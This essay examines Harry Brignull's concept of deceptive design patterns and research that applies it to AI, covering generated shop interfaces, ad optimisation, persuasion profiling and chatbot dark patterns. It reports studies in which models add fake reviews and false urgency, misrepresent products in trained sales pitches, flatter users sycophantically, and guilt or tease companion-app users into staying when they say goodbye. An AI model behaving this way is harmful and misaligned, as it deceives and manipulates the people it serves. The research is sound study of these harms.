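# Harry Brignull on manipulation and deception by AI products and chatbots

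## Who is Harry Brignull, and what has he said about AI?

Harry Brignull is a British user-experience designer, who designs products by studying how people use websites and apps. In 2010 he coined the term "dark pattern" for a design that tricks or pressures people into doing what they did not intend, and he has campaigned against such designs ever since. He now prefers the term "deceptive pattern". Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted the idea, and since about 2023 researchers, regulators and campaign groups have begun to apply it to AI products, including chatbots. Brignull himself has written little about AI, nearly all of it in one chapter of a book he published in August 2023.

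### Two examples

Preselection is the deceptive pattern in which a company makes the option that suits it the user's default. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, people donating to Donald Trump through the platform WinRed saw a pre-ticked box that made their donation recurring. Donors who overlooked it could be charged every week. Janus Boye reports in *The shadowy world of deceptive design*, his notes on a talk with Brignull, that refund demands and complaints to banks and card companies rose sharply. The money helped keep the campaign running.

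In sneaking, the company hides relevant information, such as a cost, or withholds it until the user has committed. Brignull's example in the same talk was Figma, a design tool whose users work on shared files. Pressing "Share" and choosing "Can edit" for a colleague triggered an extra charge. The same action is free in Google Docs, so people had little reason to expect a bill. Many Figma users paid with company credit cards, and the charge often went unnoticed in a larger invoice.

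Neither trick takes much skill to build, and a company can quickly see whether it makes money. Firms such as Amazon and Netflix run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a design to different users and keep whichever scores best on a chosen measure. Brignull thinks these tests can serve users well or badly, depending on what the business owner wants. He gives an economic explanation for why deceptive patterns are so common, telling Boye's audience that they are "a rational response to an under-regulated and under-enforced marketplace".

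### From "dark" to "deceptive"

The term "dark patterns" came from a conference talk that Brignull was preparing in May 2010, as he recalls in *Deceptive Patterns* (Brignull, 2023). Designers already spoke of design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems (such as the sign-in box), and of antipatterns, which are common mistakes. They had no word for a reusable design that benefits the business by harming the user. In August that year he opened darkpatterns.org, a library of such designs that named the companies behind them. The next year, in *Dark Patterns*, an article for the web-design magazine A List Apart, he wrote that web designers had never talked about deception until recently. His list of types has grown from 12 in 2019 to 16 by Boye's count.

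Brignull's original definition of deceptive patterns, from 2010, covered interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users", for instance into buying insurance along with a purchase. That wording assumes that someone meant to trick users. In his 2023 book, he calls the definition "a little out of date" and describes deceptive patterns that nobody planned, which he calls "profitable accidents". For example, a careless writer might explain a subscription's recurring charges badly, revenue jumps, and the business comes to rely on the money without understanding why it came in.

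Legislators have also made intent less central to the definition of a dark pattern. Privacy laws in California and Colorado define a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on a user's autonomy. Brignull explains autonomy as the ability to act on one's own goals while understanding the choices on offer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and other intermediaries, describes practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A definition based on effect is much easier to apply to AI than one based on intent, because a model can produce a misleading screen or sentence that no designer asked for.

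Brignull's team dropped the word "dark" from "dark patterns" on the advice of the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigned for an open web and advised the team through its Tech Policy Design Lab. The team says in deceptive.design's *About us* that it wanted to avoid language that might carry negative associations or reinforce harmful stereotypes. Its full replacement term is "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns", or "deceptive patterns" for short.

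Brignull admits that the short form is slightly inaccurate, because some of these designs manipulate people without deceiving them much. He gives the example of London Gatwick Airport, where passengers have to walk through a long, winding shop to get from security to the departure lounge. They can see that it is a shop, but they still have to go through it. In another chapter of the book, *A primer on design industry terminology*, he explains that lawyers cannot simply adopt his preferred term, because US federal law gives "deceptive" a narrow technical meaning and EU law has now defined "dark pattern". Both names remain in use for the same thing.

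### A designer among lawyers

Brignull's authority comes more from practice than academic research. According to his biography on deceptive.design, *Dr Harry Brignull*, he holds a PhD in cognitive science and has spent more than two decades in user experience. He has worked for Spotify, the British tax authority HMRC and the pensions firm Smart. He describes his role since 2010 as mainly that of "an educator, campaigner and amplifier", and credits others with most of the research that followed.

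He has also testified as an expert witness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, used him in its case against Publishers Clearing House, a company known for its prize draws. The company settled for $18.5 million. In a class action against the weight-loss app Noom, he concluded in a preliminary report for the plaintiffs that the company used deceptive design in its sign-up and cancellation processes. Noom settled for $56 million.

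In a third case, users of the tax-software company Intuit signed in above a line of small, faint text about legal terms. Over four months in 2019, only 0.55% of those who registered or logged in clicked the link to the terms. A federal judge found that a reasonable consumer would be less likely to notice the fainter text. *Harry Brignull*, his CV, quotes the court's remark that his expert opinion supported the finding. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then reversed the decision. This evidence suggests that Brignull knows screen design best, including wording, contrast and the order of steps.

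Brignull writes that he had been "a little naive" to think that naming and shaming companies might get rid of deceptive patterns, and that things have since become a lot worse. So he turned to the law. By 2023 three people with legal expertise had joined his site, by then called deceptive.design: Mark Leiser, who had helped him with the law for his book, the legal scholar Cristiana Santos, and Kosha Doshi. Brignull explains in the book's epilogue that the purpose is to let an employee who objects to a deceptive pattern tell the boss which laws it breaks and what penalties other companies have paid for it. The site now lists Leiser in its core team and Doshi among its alumni.

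This partnership makes it easy to credit Brignull with Leiser's opinions. Push Conference's *Mark Leiser* (2025), which introduces Leiser's talk on machine learning that personalises pressure on users, calls him a co-founder of deceptive.design, although the site was about thirteen years old when he joined. Their biographies on the site are a better guide to each man's expertise. Brignull's lists expert testimony on consumer protection, subscription and cancellation flows, and online manipulation. Leiser's biography, deceptive.design's *Dr Mark Leiser*, adds "AI-driven user manipulation".

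### The record on AI

Brignull has published only one chapter about AI and a shorter one on a closely related subject, both in 2023. He has given talks and interviews since then, but no published account of them reports him saying anything about AI.

Chapter 32 of the book is his only sustained treatment of AI, and its full text is free to read on deceptive.design as *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*. He wrote it in 2023, during the rush of new AI tools. He predicts that AI design tools will reproduce the deceptive patterns in their training data, that companies will let AI optimise pages without supervision, and that systems will tailor their pressure to each person's weaknesses. Much of this is openly speculative, and a good deal of the argument relies on phrases such as "we can imagine". His evidence comes from other people, chiefly Maurits Kaptein, a researcher who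 measured which persuasive techniques work on which individuals.

He also credits Leiser and Santos with the idea that closes the chapter, a scale that runs from deceptive patterns anyone can see to those hidden in the workings of a system. Their 2023 paper divides the scale into three tiers. Brignull expands these into five, a version that seems to be his own, and places AI last, as the least visible. He mentions large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only to explain training data and unpredictable behaviour. He does not discuss chatbots that flatter or befriend the people talking to them.

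In the next chapter, the two-paragraph *The risk of a techno-dystopian future*, Brignull imagines a world in which nobody can escape tracking and each customer gets a different deal. His example, taken from a 2014 research paper, is experimental vending machines in Japan that set the price after reading the customer's face and emotions. He never uses the term "AI" here, though face recognition and emotion detection plainly depend on it. He closes by responding to a complaint from ITIF, a technology policy group he calls an industry lobby, that research on deceptive patterns is alarmist. He suggests that it may not be alarmist enough.

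In 2024 Brignull appears to have spoken about subjects other than AI, since none of the three published descriptions mentions it. Boye's notes from January cover Intuit, Figma and the new European laws. In *What's the future of online manipulation fight?*, he and the podcaster Marie Potel discussed the root causes of online manipulation and the tools against it. UX London's *Harry Brignull* (2024) describes his 19 June talk as being about the design industry's failure to regulate itself.

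AI was Leiser's subject in *Beyond Clicks and Tricks* (Brignull, Leiser and Stribley, 2026), an online discussion on 16 January 2026 for Rosenfeld Media, a publisher of books on user experience. According to the organisers' summary, Brignull opened with the history of deceptive design, the author Robert Stribley discussed design that protects privacy, and Leiser closed with systems, including "AI-driven inference". The organisers also list among the key points that AI can adapt its prompts to a user's behaviour, which makes the manipulation harder to detect. They don't say who made that point, but it fits Leiser's part far better than Brignull's. The same page has ten quotations, also without names. One is obviously Brignull's, since the speaker recalls being invited to be an expert witness in an FTC case, which changed their career. Another, about systemic deceptive design being harder to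 regulate because it happens "across time and user context", sounds like Leiser, but the page doesn't confirm it.

Two months later, on 11 March, Brignull and Leiser gave a webinar at Sapienza University in Rome. The Juridical Observatory on Digital Innovation's announcement, *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design, and the Law* (2026), presents Brignull as the user-experience expert who invented the term "dark patterns" and Leiser as the expert on EU law. Its description of the event does not mention AI.

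The website Brignull founded, deceptive.design, has much more about AI than he has said himself, and nearly all of it is by other people. Its *Reading list* has a category called "Dark patterns in AI, agents, automation", which shows fourteen items dated from September 2023 to May 2026. Leiser wrote one of them and Brignull wrote none. Judging by their titles, five are about software that finds or repairs deceptive patterns, so those researchers treat AI as a remedy. Somebody on the team thought each listed work was worth reading, but that doesn't mean Brignull agrees with it.

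The layout of deceptive.design makes it easy to mistake other people's writing for Brignull's. One page, under the site's name and in its usual format, has a passage on how dark patterns "have begun to emerge in conversational AI tools". The passage comes from *AI-Powered Deception* (2025), a commentary by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group. The site's team wrote only the one-line summary at the top. The team also recommends Leiser's *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law* (2025), whose subjects include "AI-powered deceptive design" and the failure of existing laws to deal with deceptive practices, but the recommendation doesn't show that Brignull shares Leiser's conclusions.

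The Bluesky account of deceptive.design lists Brignull, Leiser, Santos and Doshi as the people who run it, but its posts are unsigned. Two posts mention AI. The first, from 18 September 2024, repeats Rachel Tobac's complaint that LinkedIn had "auto opted everyone in" to having their content train its AI tool, which is preselection applied to a new kind of data. In the second, someone on the team mocks Amazon over a listing for "knuckle dusters for self defence", joking that the company will use AI to write summaries that boost revenue but finds it too difficult to use AI to remove harmful or illegal products. That post is dated 19 March 2025, but the date is unreliable because dozens of unrelated posts have almost the same timestamp, as they would after a bulk import. Brignull may have written either post, but the account's announcement of his 2024 report for Mozilla, on how Microsoft's designs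 steer people towards its browser, refers to him in the third person.

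## How did Brignull expect AI to produce deceptive interfaces?

Brignull's first prediction about AI was that tools for generating user interfaces would soon spread. In chapter 32, on deceptive.design, he describes new software, such as Uizard Autodesigner and TeleportHQ, that turns a written request into a user interface, much as Midjourney turns one into a picture. He thought these tools were "fairly basic" in 2023.

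Websites and apps tend to contain deceptive patterns, so an AI tool trained on them will reproduce variations of those patterns unless its makers take special care to prevent it. Brignull imagines a junior designer who types "Cookie consent dialog that encourages opt-in" and gets back a deceptive design. That request is a little less innocent than he suggests, since it already favours one answer, but a designer could fulfil it honestly, for instance by explaining clearly what the cookies are for.

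He also expects AI to make design teams smaller, which would leave fewer employees to push back against deceptive patterns. The legal material on his website is meant to help those employees.

### What AI design tools produce

*Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to Brignull's example. Twenty people used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o, to build a page for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue that featured the shop's own sneaker, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. In two further rounds, they asked ChatGPT to increase sales of the sneaker or sign-ups to the newsletter. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so they excluded anyone who mentioned a specific element such as a button, asked for something to be enlarged or highlighted, or used a word like "force".

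Only six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive pattern. By the third draft all 20 did, with an average of five patterns and a maximum of nine. Discounts, invented customer reviews and limited-time messages were among the most common. This complicates Brignull's explanation, because copying from training data alone should have filled the first drafts with deceptive patterns too. It seems more likely that the model learned these techniques from its training data and mostly used them when someone asked for a commercial result.

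ChatGPT's replies often explained the changes in terms of urgency, scarcity and social proof (showing that other people have bought the product). Only one reply contained anything like a caution, and it was about annoying customers rather than misleading them. The reply proposed ticking the newsletter box in advance (preselection) and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

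Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked about morality, only four objected to things like fake reviews and false urgency. That fits Brignull's worry about the absence of colleagues, since each participant worked alone. But the study had no larger teams for comparison, and participants had little reason to object because the shop was fictional.

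In a later and much larger study, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to produce 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart, a search panel and a membership cancellation form. Designers examined every component by hand, and a pattern counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. Of 1,080 components, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive pattern and 30.6% two or more. A second experiment, on ways to reduce the patterns, brought the total to 1,296 components.

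The share of components with a deceptive pattern varied widely by type, from 5.6% of search panels to all 72 banners advertising deals. It also varied with the instructions. With no goal stated, 52.5% of components contained a deceptive pattern. When the researchers added business goals such as "Maximize conversion rate" (the share of visitors who buy), the figure rose to 68.3%. When the instructions were to make the design clear and easy to use, it was 46.7%, but the difference from the no-goal figure could be due to chance.

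The researchers defined deception broadly. About a third of the instances were either colours meant to stir emotion, such as a red button that suggests urgency, or missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy. Many shoppers wouldn't call a red sale banner a trick, and a developer might put the privacy policy elsewhere on the page. The researchers also asked each model to explain its design, and used the explanations to judge behaviour the static page couldn't show, such as what would trigger a sign-up box. So 55.8% is a reasonable estimate of how often these models produced something a specialist would question, but it probably overstates how often they produced designs an ordinary user would call deceptive.

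The models also didn't reproduce the mixture of deceptive patterns found on real shopping sites, so Brignull's phrase "the same sorts of deceptive patterns" is only roughly right. Chen and colleagues compared their results with a 2019 survey of about 11,000 such sites by Arunesh Mathur and others. On those sites, 91% of the deceptive patterns relied on social pressure or common biases, for example by claiming that stock was low. The share was 14% in the AI-generated components, where most patterns used the layout or colours to steer people. Part of the gap may come from asking for single components, which leave little room for things like customer testimonials.

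No customers used the pages in either study, so the results don't show how many people the designs would mislead, what those people would lose, or how often developers publish such drafts unchanged. Neither team used click or sales data to improve the pages, a step that comes next in Brignull's argument.

### From paperclips to pay per click

Brignull borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" thought experiment, in which an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI could make more of them without humans, because humans might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Brignull calls this science fiction, but says it becomes much more realistic if we replace the paperclip with "pay per click", the system in which advertisers pay each time someone clicks on their ad.

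Brignull's version needs a far less capable machine than Bostrom's AI, which has to work out that people might switch it off. A program can show several designs and keep the one with the most clicks without understanding people. If a misleading design gets the most clicks, the program will keep it.

When Brignull wrote, Facebook and Google already offered automated A/B testing for advertisements. An advertiser uploads several versions and starts the test, and the tool picks the winner and shows it to everyone. Brignull was relieved that a person still had to set up the test and supply the versions. He imagined a newer tool that would take a broad brief and run forever, writing its own text, publishing its own pages and learning from the results.

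In an invented example of what can go wrong, a company tests two pages for a free trial, each with 10,000 visitors. The honest page puts the monthly price next to the button, and 300 people click to start the trial. The deceptive page hides the price in small print, and 450 people click. The deceptive page wins the test because its click rate is higher, at 4.5% compared with 3%.

Suppose that 200 of those 450 people didn't realise they would have to pay. Of these, 120 get a refund and 80 never notice the charge or don't bother to complain. Even after refunds, the deceptive page has 330 paying customers and the honest one has 300. The honest page does better only if the company counts just the people who meant to subscribe, 300 against 250. Few companies measure that, and an automated tool can't take it into account unless they do.

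Meta has since automated more of this process. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers, current or former Meta employees, collected past ads that differed only in their wording. They trained one model to predict which wording would get more clicks, and then trained AdLlama to write text that this model scored highly. They would have preferred to use purchases instead of clicks, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

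In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, AdLlama raised the share of ad views that led to a click to about 3.3%, from about 3.1% with a model that imitated good ads. The main results cover clicks and the number of ads and variations, but not whether the text became less accurate. Advertisers had to approve each version before Facebook showed it, so they could reject misleading ones.

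Meta planned that by the end of 2026 a business could upload a product image, set a budget and leave the rest to AI, according to eWeek's *Meta to Fully Automate Ad Creation in 'Redefinition’ of Industry, Says Zuckerberg*. In June 2026 it announced an "end-to-end" set of tools for which advertisers supply only context and guidance, as Hale (2026) reports in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. Its Advantage+ system already determines who sees which version of an ad, where and at what price, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Advantage+*. These products do much of what Brignull imagined, though for advertisements and not whole websites, and none of this shows that they make ads more deceptive.

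The closest test of that question is a simulation in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which two small language models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products. Another model played 20 customers, who chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning pitches. They then checked how often the pitches misrepresented the product. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

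Misrepresentation rose slightly in both models. The Llama model's rate went from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60% under the more elaborate of two training methods. El and Zou call this a 14% increase, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time. For the other model, Qwen, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% while simulated sales hardly improved, so the false claims don't seem to have helped much. The experiment supports Brignull's view of the direction of the effect, but nearly all the pitches were still accurate after one round of training.

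### Are deceptive patterns inevitable?

Brignull says that deceptive patterns are "inevitable" if the AI tool has "no ethical guide rails or concepts of legal compliance". He reasons that they are common and easy to build, and that they generally get more clicks than honest designs. The condition matters because developers of commercial models usually train them to avoid some kinds of harm. Such models still often produced deceptive patterns, but 44% of the components in Chen and colleagues' first experiment had none.

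Better instructions may reduce deceptive patterns. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini and DeepSeek three new sets of instructions for six of the components. Without these instructions, 54.2% of these components contained a deceptive pattern. Telling the models to avoid deceptive design lowered this to 48.6%, defining deception for them lowered it to 45.8%, and giving them a list of human values such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy lowered it to 38.9%. The differences across all the conditions were not statistically significant, and the improvement from the list of values came entirely from Gemini, whose count of deceptive components fell from 22 out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

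Other studies also found that instructions did not reliably prevent manipulation or deception. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, when asked to make parts of a website less manipulative, removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new deceptive patterns. In El and Zou's simulation, misrepresentation rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

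Instructions like these would also be less effective with Brignull's unattended tool than for a designer who wants a single page. Suppose the tool writes ten drafts, and each independently has a 38.9% chance of containing a deceptive pattern. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.611¹⁰, or more than 99%. If the deceptive draft gets the most clicks, the tool will keep it. To prevent this, someone would have to check every draft before publication or make the tool optimise for something better than clicks. Otherwise, "inevitable" is close to the truth if deceptive designs do get more clicks, though Brignull gives no figures for that in the chapter.

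### Using deceptive patterns to promote AI

Companies also use familiar deceptive patterns to get people to use AI or supply data for it. In 2024, deceptive.design reposted a complaint about LinkedIn's default setting for training AI on users' data. Settings like that can be much harder to find than WinRed's pre-ticked box. On X, users had to go through five steps to stop the company training AI on their data, according to *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025).

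Beignon and colleagues mostly studied how companies push people to use AI features. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 existing apps and programs. The examples came from their own software, friends, colleagues and social media, so the collection can't show how common the practices are. In the note-taking app Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant by accident. Snapchat kept its assistant above all other conversations, and users couldn't remove it. In some apps, the only way to refuse an AI feature was to choose an option like "maybe later".

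The researchers argue that Brignull's early definition, which centred on tricks, "falls short" here because people know they are using AI and suffer no immediate loss, such as an unwanted purchase. They think the problem is that companies force people to adopt it. But Brignull's team now uses a fuller term that also covers manipulation and coercion, as in his Gatwick Airport example. Their objection is therefore stronger against the word "deceptive" than against his wider idea. They have a stronger point about who is harmed, because their main concern is AI's environmental damage, which affects everyone and not just the person using the app.

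## Can AI fit manipulation to the person, and does a chatbot do it?

Brignull also worries about systems that pick a different design for each person, rather than showing everyone the winner of an A/B test. In chapter 32, on deceptive.design, he calls this persuasion profiling, in which a company records which persuasive techniques work on someone and chooses later messages accordingly. He uses the term almost interchangeably with hypernudging, which means steering people in ways that continually adapt to data about them.

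In Brignull's simplest example, a system detects that someone gives in to time pressure more readily than to other tactics, and shows that person more deceptive patterns that use it. He then imagines systems that exploit disabilities. Someone with dyslexia might get more trick wording when signing a contract, and someone with dyscalculia, who has difficulty with numbers, might get confusing combinations of offers, bundles and durations. He says such practices are easy to imagine, but doesn't claim that any company uses them.

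### How a system learns what works on someone

Maurits Kaptein, the researcher Brignull relies on most here, helped build a working system. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) describes a commercial fitness service whose customers wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Customers who hadn't done so for several days got an email reminder. The system varied how the email tried to persuade them, for example by citing an authority or mentioning that other people had complied. In a six-month trial with 1,129 users, the researchers found that reminders worked better when adapted to each person's responses.

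Such a system has to recognise the person, make the same request in several ways and measure whether each one worked. It then estimates how likely each message is to succeed. Because it has seldom seen one person respond many times, it combines that person's record with everyone else's:

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times the person has seen the message, k is the number of times it worked, μ is its success rate among all users, and M is the weight the system gives to that general rate. Suppose time pressure works on 20% of customers, but has worked on one customer four times out of five. If M is 10, the estimate for that customer is (4 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 40%. The customer's own record counts for more as they see the message more often.

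For each message, the system draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates, then sends the message with the highest draw. Early estimates of these rates are unreliable, so the system uses random draws to keep testing messages it has little data on, rather than always sending the one with the highest estimate.

This method doesn't require knowing why a message works, so a company could learn that convoluted wording works on a particular person without ever detecting dyslexia. That makes Brignull's example more plausible than it first sounds. But the method requires many trials on the same person, and people rarely sign contracts. The company would have to learn from something more frequent, such as clicks, or group similar customers.

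Prices can vary from person to person too. Brignull says the Japanese vending machines in chapter 33 show a price only after calculating the most the customer is likely to pay. This is a different prediction from a persuasion profile, and it may involve no trick wording, since the customer sees the true price before paying, though without knowing that somebody else would have paid less.

### The snacking study

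Brignull's main evidence that profiling works is an experiment Kaptein and colleagues reported in *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012). They first tested a questionnaire on 215 people to measure how susceptible each person was to different kinds of social influence. Then, in a two-week experiment with 73 people, they sent participants text messages encouraging them to snack less. People whose messages matched their questionnaire scores cut down more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched messages.

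Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed data from the same project with stricter inclusion rules. Of the 333 people who filled in the questionnaire, 112 started the online food diary and only 55 made at least two entries in each week. Participants got no messages in the first week and one a day in the second, and the researchers compared how many unhealthy snacks they reported. Matched and random messages both worked significantly better than mismatched ones, but did not differ significantly from each other.

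Brignull writes that matched messages persuaded people more effectively than any others. The reanalysis supports a weaker claim, that avoiding the wrong message helps. A company that already sends everyone a mixture might gain little from profiling. But the matched group had only 21 people and the random group 18, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from matching.

The snack messages also differed greatly from commercial deception. They tried to persuade people without deceiving them, they encouraged something that many participants probably wanted to do anyway, and nobody stood to lose money. The fitness trial is closer to Brignull's subject because it measured what paying customers did, but a reminder to upload data still helps the customer. Together, these experiments show that a company can build persuasion profiles. They also give some reason to think the profiles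 work, but they don't show that profiles make people easier to cheat.

### Cambridge Analytica and Brexit

Brignull also links persuasion profiling to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data about Facebook users from a Cambridge academic. He writes that people in the UK were covertly sent personalised political messages based on illegally acquired profiles, "thereby influencing the result of the Brexit referendum", but the official investigation contradicts this.

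Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spent three years on the case and examined 42 computers and 31 servers, among other material. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) stood by its earlier view that Cambridge Analytica and the related firm SCL Elections took no part in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. The companies' data was mostly about American voters. Some of their staff were worried about the leadership's public statements about the company's influence.

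Targeted advertising did play a part in the referendum. AggregateIQ, a company the ICO describes as associated with Cambridge Analytica, used personal data from the Vote Leave campaign to find similar people on Facebook. The ICO also gives an example of advertisers targeting voters according to how persuadable they were. But an advertiser can know who might change their mind without knowing which technique would persuade them, and the ICO was investigating the use of personal data, not its effect on votes. Brignull would have done better to leave the referendum out, since his argument doesn't need it.

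### From text messages to conversation

The experts who wrote the snacking messages left out two well-known forms of persuasion, liking and reciprocity, because they thought text messages couldn't convey them. Liking requires a friendly relationship, and reciprocity requires doing someone a favour. A chatbot can at least give the impression of both. Anthropomorphic design is therefore an obvious place to look for deceptive patterns, because it makes a machine seem to have human feelings, a personality or a relationship with the user.

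From his published work, Brignull doesn't appear to have studied whether AI can fit manipulation to the person or whether chatbots do it. In the research that follows, other people extend his concept.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models from 2022 to 2024. They used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, writing some themselves and generating the rest with language models. Each model answered every prompt once. Three of the tested models then judged all the answers, and human experts reviewed samples of their judgements.

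| Behaviour | What counted | Average share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or something else other than a chatbot | 35% |
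| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own company or products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views, even slightly dishonestly | 13% |

The overall average was 48%. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the figure doesn't measure how often people meet them in ordinary use. They also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The models are now at least two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

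Some of the categories differ greatly from Brignull's. Sneaking in his sense benefits the company, as Figma's unexpected charge did, whereas a summary that changes the meaning of a text may benefit nobody. Harmful generation fits even less well, since the user often gets what they asked for. Leaving that category out lowers the average only slightly, to about 47%.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is the category closest to persuasion profiling. For example, a chatbot might encourage doubts about climate change in someone who mentions reading sceptical articles. It fits its answer to the person without a stored profile, because the person has just supplied the information. Sycophancy was the rarest behaviour in the test. But single answers can't show what happens over weeks of conversation, when a chatbot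 could learn much more about someone.

### When the user says goodbye

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or source of emotional support. Many of the companies that run these apps make money from advertising or subscriptions, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when someone tries to leave.

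De Freitas and colleagues first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. They then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, which ended with a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". They call these 1,200 messages "real farewells", although the users were simulated and only the replies came from real apps.

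Across five of the apps, the chatbot gave a manipulative reply 37.4% of the time, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot made the user feel they were leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described it physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness, never gave a manipulative reply. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

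Three randomised experiments followed, with nearly 3,500 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received an ordinary goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who received the reply "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four manipulative replies kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

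The teaser kept people talking by making them curious, and several of the other replies provoked them into answering back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. This fits Brignull's concept well, because the reply got people to do something they had just said they didn't want to do, even if it took only a minute or so.

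The study is weaker evidence for personalised manipulation, because the apps gave these replies after only four exchanges, in new accounts or fresh conversations. In the second experiment, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, and it required no knowledge of the user. A companion app could easily build a persuasion profile, because it can recognise the user, try different replies and time how long the person stays, but this study doesn't show that any app does so.

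In the third experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one, 74 after a coercive one and 43 after the teaser, although people still found the teaser more manipulative than the neutral reply. If customers behaved as they said they would, companies would have a reason to drop the needy and coercive replies but not the teaser, which worked best.

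In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology published a much broader survey of the subject, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The researchers went through existing lists of dark patterns and kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, keeping people engaged in ways that undermine their autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

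Some of the researchers' examples could have appeared on a website in 2010. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes an app called Cute AI that asks people who want to leave to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". This is confirmshaming, which makes people feel bad for refusing. Other examples depend on conversation. When the researchers asked a Meta chatbot to promise to keep a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul," although the company may receive whatever the user types.

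Luria told 404 Media it was surprising that dark patterns "aren't just common" but affect all the major chatbots. The report can't establish how common they are, because the researchers took their examples from published cases and a few exploratory prompts. It is more useful as a list of things to test for.

### Does it count if nobody intended it?

Flattery is harder to trace to a person than the words "still leave cruelly", which a designer wrote or at least could have removed. De Freitas and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on people's preferences. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will make the model more agreeable, even if nobody at the company asked for flattery. Behaviour that arises from training in this way, without a designer specifying it, is called emergent.

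Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, wrote a definition to cover such cases. They define LLM dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive conversational strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Honest advice can steer people this way too, so the definition depends heavily on the words "manipulative or deceptive". The researchers are also inconsistent about intent, first saying that they are keeping the concept's focus on "manipulative intent" and later that they take no position on what developers intended.

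Their study shows why it is hard to rely on users' judgement instead. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed things like false authority, commercial bias and invasions of privacy, but often missed flattery and excessive length or treated them as normal. A smaller group accepted or even preferred some of the manipulative answers because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

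Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that chatbots often mislead people through ordinary qualities such as friendliness and ease of use. They borrow the idea of "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale. They also think users help produce the deception by treating the chatbot as a person and attributing to it feelings it lacks. One of their examples is a lawsuit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and encouraged his dependence on it. This is a position paper with no data of its own.

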